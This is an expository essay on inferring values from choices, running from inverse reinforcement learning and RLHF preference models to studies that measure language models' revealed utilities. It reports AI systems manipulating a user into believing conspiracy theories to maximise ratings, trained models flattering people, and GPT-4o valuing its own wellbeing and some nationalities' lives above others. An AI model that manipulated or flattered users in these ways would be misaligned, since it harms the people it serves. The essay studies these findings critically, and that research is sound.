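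(**P**ₐ₁ − **P**ₐ)(**I** − *γ***P**ₐ₁)⁻¹**R** ≥ 0.

**P**ₐ is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another after action *a*, and **I** is the identity matrix. The product (**I** − *γ***P**ₐ₁)⁻¹**R** lists the value of each state if the agent keeps following its policy. So in every state, the agent's usual action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. These inequalities are linear in the rewards, so a linear program can search through the rewards that satisfy them.

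To choose among these, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that make the agent's action much better than the next best one, and that are small or zero in most states. These rules exclude the zero reward and give simple answers, but they are guesses about what rewards tend to look like. If Maya only slightly prefers her usual route, the first rule overstates her preference.

Some changes to a reward function never affect which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Adding the same amount to every reward is another, as long as all possible journeys have the same number of steps. A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*, which *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, credits to a 1999 paper by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds

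*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Without discounting, this could mean that Maya gains 5 points whenever she enters a park and loses 5 whenever she leaves one. If she starts and finishes outside the parks, the points cancel on every route. With discounting, they add up over an endless journey to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where she starts. An observer who inferred this reward function would predict her route correctly, but might also conclude that she hates leaving parks.

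Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite demonstrations or comparisons. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that more varied data can reduce this ambiguity when the agent's choices are partly random, as in a logit model. If observers see such an agent act on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, they can identify the reward up to an added constant. A second discount factor helps because shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged when *γ* is 0.9 will generally change it when *γ* is 0.5. But observers have to assume that the reward was the same both times, so this method relies more heavily on the assumption of stable values.

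### Testing for a utility function first

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that the agent maximises something. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) instead starts with Afriat's theorem, which gives a test of whether any utility function fits the agent's choices. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) had already used the theorem this way.

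In Krishnamurthy's main example, the operators of a drone want to know whether an enemy radar is adapting its signals to maximise some utility function. They treat the drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as quantities, then check the record for violations of GARP. If there are none, they construct a set of utility functions that fit the record and use it to predict how the radar will respond to new manoeuvres. Krishnamurthy argues that a single estimate of the utility function isn't useful here, because the utility is only ordinal.

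The operators have an advantage over an economist studying past purchases, because they can choose manoeuvres that make the radar's budgets cross. But the radar's designers may try to disguise its utility function, which shoppers rarely do. The test treats each response as a separate purchase within a known budget, so to use it on Maya, whose early turns limit her later ones, an analyst would have to treat each journey as one choice and know which journeys were open to her.

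### Learning rewards from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't demonstrate, such as a well-executed backflip. So researchers also show people two short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. Language model developers do something similar with pairs of responses, in a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

The standard model adds up the rewards in each segment and puts the totals into the logit formula, so it predicts that people are more likely to prefer the segment with the higher total. The learning algorithm then estimates the reward function from people's answers by maximum likelihood.

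Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge segments by their total reward. Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will be split evenly between them, but most people would surely prefer the first.

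Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have certain results, this *regret* is

regret = V*(start) − [ΣR + V*(end)],

where V* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. The robot starts at −5. After two steps towards the goal it is at −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is at −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If we put regret into the logit formula in place of total reward, with lower regret being better, the first segment wins 98% of the time.

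The two models agree when both segments begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Otherwise, the standard model can leave out information that matters:

- Adding 2 to every reward turns a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1. Both segments' totals rise by 4, so the predicted comparisons don't change. But the best policy is now to avoid the goal for ever.
- Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and the alternative is a certain 0. A person who judges totals without error ranks winning first, the certain 0 second and losing third, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Only the larger prize makes the gamble worth taking.
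- If each segment is a single step, as in much of the work on language models, the comparisons carry no information about the discount factor.

Noise in the comparisons would help with the gamble, because the share of people who prefer one outcome to another depends on the size of the difference between them. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons, noisy or not, identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

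To find out how people actually judge, researchers taught participants to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40–50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

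| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a probability. The regret model predicts people's answers better than the standard model, but neither predicts them well. The difference mattered more when Knox and colleagues used the answers to train policies. The regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often with batches of about 18 to 90 answers, while both models always did with about 180 or more. However, they had collected some of the pairs solely to help the standard model, and without those pairs it did worse than moving at random.

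A system that assumes people judge by total reward could also be misled if they judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. In the robot example, each step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and each step away has a regret of 2, so the system would learn rewards of 0 and −2 for those steps. These rewards lead the robot to the goal until someone moves it. The true reward, −1 for every step until the goal, would still be correct after the move. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores the opposite remedy, getting people to make comparisons in the way the model assumes.

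### Wrong assumptions about the agent

Small errors in what the observer assumes can have large effects on the inferred reward. Suppose Maya rides past one café to reach another that is three steps further on. If *γ* is 0.9, the second café must be worth at least 1/0.9³ (about 1.4) times as much to her as the first. If *γ* is 0.5, it must be worth at least 8 times as much. An observer who assumes too low a discount factor can therefore mistake Maya's patience for a strong preference for the second café.

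Skalse and Abate (*Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) point out that every method needs some model of how behaviour depends on reward, and that no simple model can fully capture how people behave. Richer models allow for more kinds of mistake, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observed behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations aren't enough to tell an agent's mistakes from its goals.

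Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and memory. If Maya takes a wrong turn at a complicated junction, her limited attention is a better explanation than a wish to get lost. Under this assumption, a planner that works hard to defeat its own goals is very unlikely. The observer also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. But the observer then has to estimate how hard each decision was for the person, and a wrong estimate would distort the inferred reward much as a wrong discount factor does.

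### When the system can change the reward

Machines that learn what people want usually act on what they learn, and their actions can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the reward function depend on the person's current state of mind, which the machine can affect.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob does not want to see them, even if he would later become a believer, and he rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Three exposures total +100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him.

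We could count Bob's ratings differently. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including these four.

| Whose rating counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keeps him one |
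| Every view Bob could come to hold, each of which must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

They compare the first rule to recommender systems that maximise clicks, and the second to language models trained on people's judgements of finished responses. Both comparisons are simplified, but the second would help explain why such models sometimes flatter people.

Counting only the starting view doesn't always prevent unwanted influence either. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his original reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy. The last rule in the table is the safest, but it can prevent the system from doing anything useful, because one dissenting view can block a change.

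The numbers in these examples are invented, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between Bob's two views depends on them. If the first exposure lowered his reward by 1,000 instead of 100, converting him would still increase the total reward, but only if the system planned at least 12 steps ahead. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust.

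Suppose instead that the system is a fitness coach, and Bob hates his first session but comes to love training. His ratings are again −100 and then +100, but many people would now want the system to go ahead. We can't use the ratings alone to explain why the two cases differ. We also need a view about which changes of mind are legitimate, and Bob's choices before and after his change of mind don't provide one.

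### The case against a single scale

Even if Bob's values never changed, a reward function might not be able to represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a sum of rewards for separate moments can't easily express the value of keeping a promise. Whether it is good to give a friend $10 today depends on what you said last week, which isn't part of today's state unless the designer includes it.

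David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that reward maximisation can describe any task an intelligent agent can accomplish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replied that this works only if each state includes all the relevant history. A designer can add a record of promises to the state, which seems a good solution when we know what matters. But if we add the whole past, no state occurs twice, which causes the same problem as labelling every option with its menu and date.

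Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that some values don't share a scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better without finding the two equally good. If the options were equal, an extra $100 for moving would settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 that found incomplete preferences in practice.

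A defender of utility can answer that the person must eventually stay or go, and that a model with noise can represent their hesitation. In a logit model, two equally good options each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a $100 bonus for leaving barely changes that. This answer works well for predicting how many people will emigrate, but less well if a machine is going to decide for someone, because it would treat the extra $100 as a sufficient reason to move them.

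Observers can look for gaps in people's preferences by letting them decline to choose. Knox and colleagues let participants in their experiment answer "can't tell", but left those answers out of their analysis. Some people who gave that answer may only have found the map confusing, so a better test would also ask why they couldn't tell.

Reward functions are compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a list of comparisons between entire possible histories would be enormous and of little use in a new situation. They think reward functions suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For other decisions, they propose scoring each option separately on each value, then combining the scores only as far as the person would in that context. For the emigrant, a country with both more freedom and more security than another would rank higher, while the choice between a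 freer country and a more secure one could stay open.

The result can look like the range of weights that fits Maya's route. Watching Maya on more routes will narrow her range if she has definite weights, but more observations of the emigrant won't reveal a fixed rate of exchange between freedom and security if the emigrant has none.

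## Measuring the values of language models from their choices

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers. "Prefers" here means only that the answers follow a pattern. They can start afresh with each question, so earlier answers don't affect later ones, and they can change the wording one word at a time. This makes language models convenient subjects for the consistency tests that economists developed for shoppers.

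But the model's answer usually has no consequences; for example, a model that picks a kayak doesn't receive one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes its main method as asking for stated preferences. A model might rank outcomes consistently when every question has the same form, but rank them differently when the form changes. Even a ranking that stays the same under every rewording may not affect how the model writes an essay or books a flight.

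### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

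Pooling a model's answers assumes that the value of an outcome stays the same across different wordings, orders and alternatives. It doesn't require assuming stability over time, because the model itself doesn't change between questions. The format doesn't let the model decline to answer, so it also assumes that the model either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them.

The researchers then fitted a Thurstone model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility *μ*ₓ and standard deviation *σ*ₓ, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

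P = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks *x* about 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it picks *x* only 64% of the time. This step involves no aggregation, because each outcome gets its own numbers whatever it contains. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

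The answers were fairly orderly. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. A single set of utilities fitted the answers of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. In more capable models, the value of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average value of its prizes, as expected utility requires.

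To compare different amounts of the same thing, such as the lives of people from one country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* can differ between countries. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model cares less about each further life. The utility scale depends on how often the answers vary. If a model found 100 lives as hard to tell from 200 as 10 from 20, its answers would produce a logarithmic curve even if it valued every life equally.

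An *exchange rate* is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number in another. Setting the curves for countries X and Y equal gives

*N*(X) = *N*(Y)^(*a*(Y)/*a*(X)) × exp((*b*(Y) − *b*(X)) / *a*(X)).

If both slopes are 1 and *b* is 2.3 higher for Y, 10 lives in X match one in Y, and 1,000 match 100. If Y's slope is 1.2 instead, 10 lives in X still match one in Y, but about 2,500 are needed to match 100, so the rate rises from 10 to 25 lives in X per life in Y. Quoting one rate for all quantities therefore reintroduces the assumption of linear aggregation, even though the curves aren't linear.

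Exchange rates don't require cardinal utility, because they depend only on which amounts the model ranks equally. But calling them trades assumes additive separability, meaning that the value of saving people in X doesn't depend on what happens to people in Y. This would be false for someone who cared about equal treatment and so valued saving people in X more if people in Y had also been saved. The questions can't test the assumption, because each option described people from only one country.

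### The results for GPT-4o

In the best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. It also valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. In a similar comparison between religions, it valued the lives of about 10 Christians as much as the life of 1 atheist. The researchers note that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly.

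They left out any curve that fitted badly, but a good fit doesn't make every exchange rate meaningful. One rate in their comparison of the wellbeing of particular people was 6.4 × 10²¹. The curves in that comparison covered amounts from about 0.1 to 10 years of healthy life, so the rate extrapolates far beyond that range. Dividing by a small slope can easily produce such figures. If two curves differ by 2.5 in *b* and the first has a slope of 0.05, the formula gives exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. It would be safer to conclude that no amount in the tested range made up for the difference.

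The same comparison suggested that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This result depends on how the model interprets "you". In a smaller test of GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, a critic found that the model valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when a note added that "you" meant an AI assistant. Some of GPT-4o's apparent selfishness may therefore come from answering as a person would.

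Mazeika and colleagues also measured how models discount delayed money. The models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer, and fitted a constant rate poorly. The researchers excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

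They also assumed that utility is linear in money. As with Finn, assuming square-root utility instead would make the model look more patient, but it wouldn't turn a hyperbolic curve into constant discounting.

### When the answer depends on the order

*Utility Engineering* (2025) averaged models' answers over both orders of the options. Critics noticed that for some pairs, the order affected the answer more than the outcomes did. An updated version of the paper defends the averaging, arguing that a model with no preference may always answer "A" when forced to choose.

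For example, when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever order the options were listed in. When the researchers raised the money to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Across many models, treating "always A" as a 50–50 preference also predicted new answers much better than using the answers from one order.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers weren't just a habit of answering "A". But the example doesn't show that the model was exactly indifferent. If $3,000 were exactly as good as the car, $3,100 would be better, and the model should choose it in either order. If it kept answering "A", its preference would be either incomplete or too weak to overcome its bias towards "A".

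Averaging answers over both orders can also hide preferences. Suppose a logit model describes the answers, and one outcome's utility is 1 unit higher. Without a position bias, the language model would choose that outcome 73% of the time. If being listed first adds 5 units, the language model chooses the preferred outcome almost every time it comes first and about 2% of the time it comes second. The average is 51%, which looks like near-indifference. The averaged answers can still rank the two outcomes correctly, but they greatly understate the difference.

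### A reworded question

The study did not test whether GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for one Japanese life, the reported ratio, when comparing charities, advising an army or setting safety standards for workers. The questions also left open whether choosing one option meant that the people in the other would die.

One critic reran the experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini using the published code and a more explicit question. The original question might ask the model to choose between 600 Christians surviving a terminal illness and 500 Muslims surviving one. The new version added to each option that the other group dies. With this addition, the models' preferences between religions and between nationalities became much weaker. The addition should have changed little if the models had understood the original question as a choice between two groups.

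The critic suggested that the models had been judging which piece of news they would rather hear. News can be good or bad for reasons unrelated to the value of a life. An American's recovery from malaria is good for the patient, but news of it also suggests that malaria is spreading in the United States. An analyst who ignored this could mistake a belief about disease for a low value on American lives, the same problem as with Jo's umbrella.

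The study's lead author replied that people die of terminal illnesses everywhere, so learning of some cases in one country reveals little else. That seems right about the illness, but it doesn't explain why the rewording mattered so much. He also said the team meant the models to compare states of the world implied by news, and agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. He thinks the new wording describes different states, so he sees no reason to expect exactly the same utilities.

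He also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared this to the difference between quick and careful thinking in people, and accepted that the models don't have a single utility function. The 10-to-1 ratio is therefore best read as describing GPT-4o's immediate answers to one form of question. It could still matter if a system used the model to make quick judgements of that kind.

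Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes to the questions. They translated them into six languages, altered the punctuation, phrasing and labels, and placed them after long passages of software code. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated, but a correlation can miss the change the critic found. If every gap in *b* between countries halved while the slopes stayed at 1, the old and new country values would have a correlation of 1, but an exchange rate of 10 would fall to about 3.2.

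Instructions can also change the ranking itself. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular American politicians, its utilities when answering as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The values an analyst infers are therefore those of a model under a particular set of instructions.

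### Valuing items and comparing offers

Some systems use a language model to estimate what a person would want. For example, someone describes their taste in hotels, the model estimates how much they would pay for various rooms, and a program picks the best deal. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single utility function could reproduce such estimates. The estimates are a model's judgements about someone else's preferences, so the test doesn't concern what the model itself values.

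They used two kinds of question. An item question asks for the most the person would pay for an item. An offer question describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers. A positive answer means the second offer is better, since its price would have to rise to make the person indifferent.

Suppose a language model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $180 for a room by the station and $260 for a room by the sea, and the rooms cost $150 and $200. The station room is then worth $30 more than its price and the sea room $60 more, so when the model compares the two offers directly, it should rate the sea room as $30 better. If it rates the sea room as only $5 better, its answers to the two kinds of question differ by $25, even though both favour the sea room. A test that checks only for cycles in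 the ranking would miss this inconsistency.

Ford and colleagues also compared direct answers about the difference in value between two offers with the sum of the differences found by going through a third offer. For example, if the second offer is $20 better than the first, and the third is $15 better than the second, the third should be $35 better than the first.

The researchers combined all the questions by finding the set of item values that came closest to the average answers. In the hotel example, the best-fitting values are about $188 and $252, which miss each of the three answers by about $8. Repeating the questions reduces random variation in the averages, but it can't remove a lasting disagreement between them.

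The test allows each item to have any value, so features such as the view and the location can interact freely, but it assumes quasilinear utility. A pay rise could explain why Dan failed a test of that assumption. The traveller's income doesn't change between questions, so a change in the value of money is a much less plausible explanation for a failure here.

Ford and colleagues tested six models on examples involving flights, apartments and hotels, and found large and persistent inconsistencies, especially between answers to item questions and answers to offer questions. This is a practical problem for a booking system, because the deal it picks could depend on which question its designer chose. The test can't show which answers are closer to what the traveller wants. People's choices between bets can also contradict the prices they put on them, so a model could be inconsistent partly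 because it imitates people accurately.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model would do better work to bring about an outcome it ranks highly. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving different animals, and enacting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every combination of model and outcome type. Each model's ranking was therefore very consistent in this format.

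The models then did four writing tasks: an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, and a translation from Chinese to English. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

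If the preferred outcomes worked as incentives, entries written for them should win more than half the time. The researchers used 8,400 pairs and excluded ties. They also ran three comparisons to check that writing quality could change and that the judges could detect the change.

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
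| Urged to perform well, not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but urging the model to perform well helped in 25. Urging also lengthened failure reports by about 66 words on average, while a high-ranked outcome lengthened them by less than 2. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essay. The models could have written better entries for high-ranked outcomes, because those entries were no better than the ordinary ones, which urging easily improved on.

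This is strong evidence against a large effect on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the rankings have no influence on behaviour at all. Urging a model to write well did improve quality, but that is an instruction about the task, so it doesn't show that a reward can improve quality. The models may have learned in training to give every user the same quality of work unless told otherwise. They may also have had no reason to believe that an essay competition would save 1,000 lives.

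The results for harmful outcomes partly address this objection. Entries written for these outcomes were worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models did respond to what the sponsor would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that the models had probably learned to avoid in training. The drop in quality may reflect that training rather than a general tendency to work harder for higher-ranked outcomes.

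Rankings may matter more when the behaviour is a choice. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found models' preferences reflected in their advice about donations and in which requests they refused, but found mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. That makes sense if the utilities summarise which options a model selects, because advising someone to give to one charity instead of another is much closer to the original forced choice than writing a better translation.

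In an earlier test of this sort, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The critic who reran the experiments objected that the study had tested only what models say they would do. The lead author replied that what a language model says is effectively what it does, which is true when a person acts on its answer or a program carries it out. The critic then pointed out that the question was obviously hypothetical, and the author answered that researchers can study a model's decisions even if it doesn't think the situation is real. That is true, but the painting question tests only whether the ranking carries over from one kind of answer to another.

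### Forced answers and the gap between words and choices

Other researchers compare the principles a model endorses with its choices in detailed scenarios, and often find that they don't match. The size of the mismatch depends partly on which answers the researchers allow the model to give.

A forced-choice question can create an apparent gap between a model's stated and revealed values. Suppose a model must answer yes or no when asked whether honesty matters more than kindness, and it answers yes. In 100 scenarios where the two conflict, it then chooses the kind option 60 times. If it could have answered that the two matter equally, it might have done so, and its choices would not have contradicted its answer.

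Letting the model decline to choose in the scenarios could change the result again. If it declined in 90 of them, the comparison would rest on the other 10, which might not be typical. Dropping the neutral answers shows the model's stronger preferences, while forcing an answer shows what it does when it has to act. Both can be useful, but a change in the gap between the two methods isn't evidence that the model's values have changed.

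### Measuring beliefs as well as choices

When outcomes are uncertain, a model's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its values. Yamin and co-authors therefore elicit a model's beliefs along with its choices before fitting a cost function, which assigns a cost to each kind of mistake.

Suppose a model advises people like Jo, states the chance of rain each time, and recommends an umbrella whenever that chance is above 20%. This advice is consistent with the view that getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella.

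Stating the chances also makes the account easier to refute. If the model recommends an umbrella at a 15% chance of rain but not at 25%, no fixed value for staying dry fits both answers. Random variation could explain one such case, but not a regular pattern.

The remaining assumption is that the model acts on the probability it states. If it says 20% but its advice follows an estimate of 40%, the weight it gives to getting wet is 2.5, half the analyst's figure. If the model always stated half its estimate, its advice would still be consistent, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal the error. Comparing the stated chances with how often it rains wouldn't test the assumption either, because that measures whether the forecasts are accurate, and a model can act on an inaccurate forecast.

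### Training models to satisfy the axioms

Developers could train models to choose consistently, as well as test whether they do. Andrews proposes training models towards satisfying the axioms of rational choice. In a simple version, developers would look for cycles in a model's answers and adjust the model until cycles became rarer.

A more consistent model would be easier to predict and harder for a trader to exploit through a series of swaps. If a booking assistant gave the same values in answer to item questions and offer questions, its recommendations would no longer depend on which type of question the designer chose.

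But the axioms don't determine which values a model should have. A model that always counted one Japanese life as equal to 10 American lives could satisfy all of them. Training could make such a ratio more stable without making it more acceptable. If a model treats two groups equally in one format and unequally in another, removing the contradiction requires changing at least one answer, but consistency alone gives no reason to keep the equal treatment.

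The result would also depend on how the developers describe the options. If the training data recorded both the last apple in a bowl and one of two apples as "an apple", training could remove the politeness that Sen's dinner guest showed by leaving the last apple. Developers would have to decide which differences between situations matter before they could tell which answers were mistakes.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to shift a small model's values by training it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model played the assembly's members, using profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 41.7% to 79.6%.

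This shows that training can change a model's answers to unseen questions, at least in the same format, but not that the model would act on the new values elsewhere. After either kind of training, a good score on forced choices would also be weaker evidence than before, because the model would have practiced for the test. Developers would need to test the model with new wordings, questions about prices, and tasks in which its choices have consequences.
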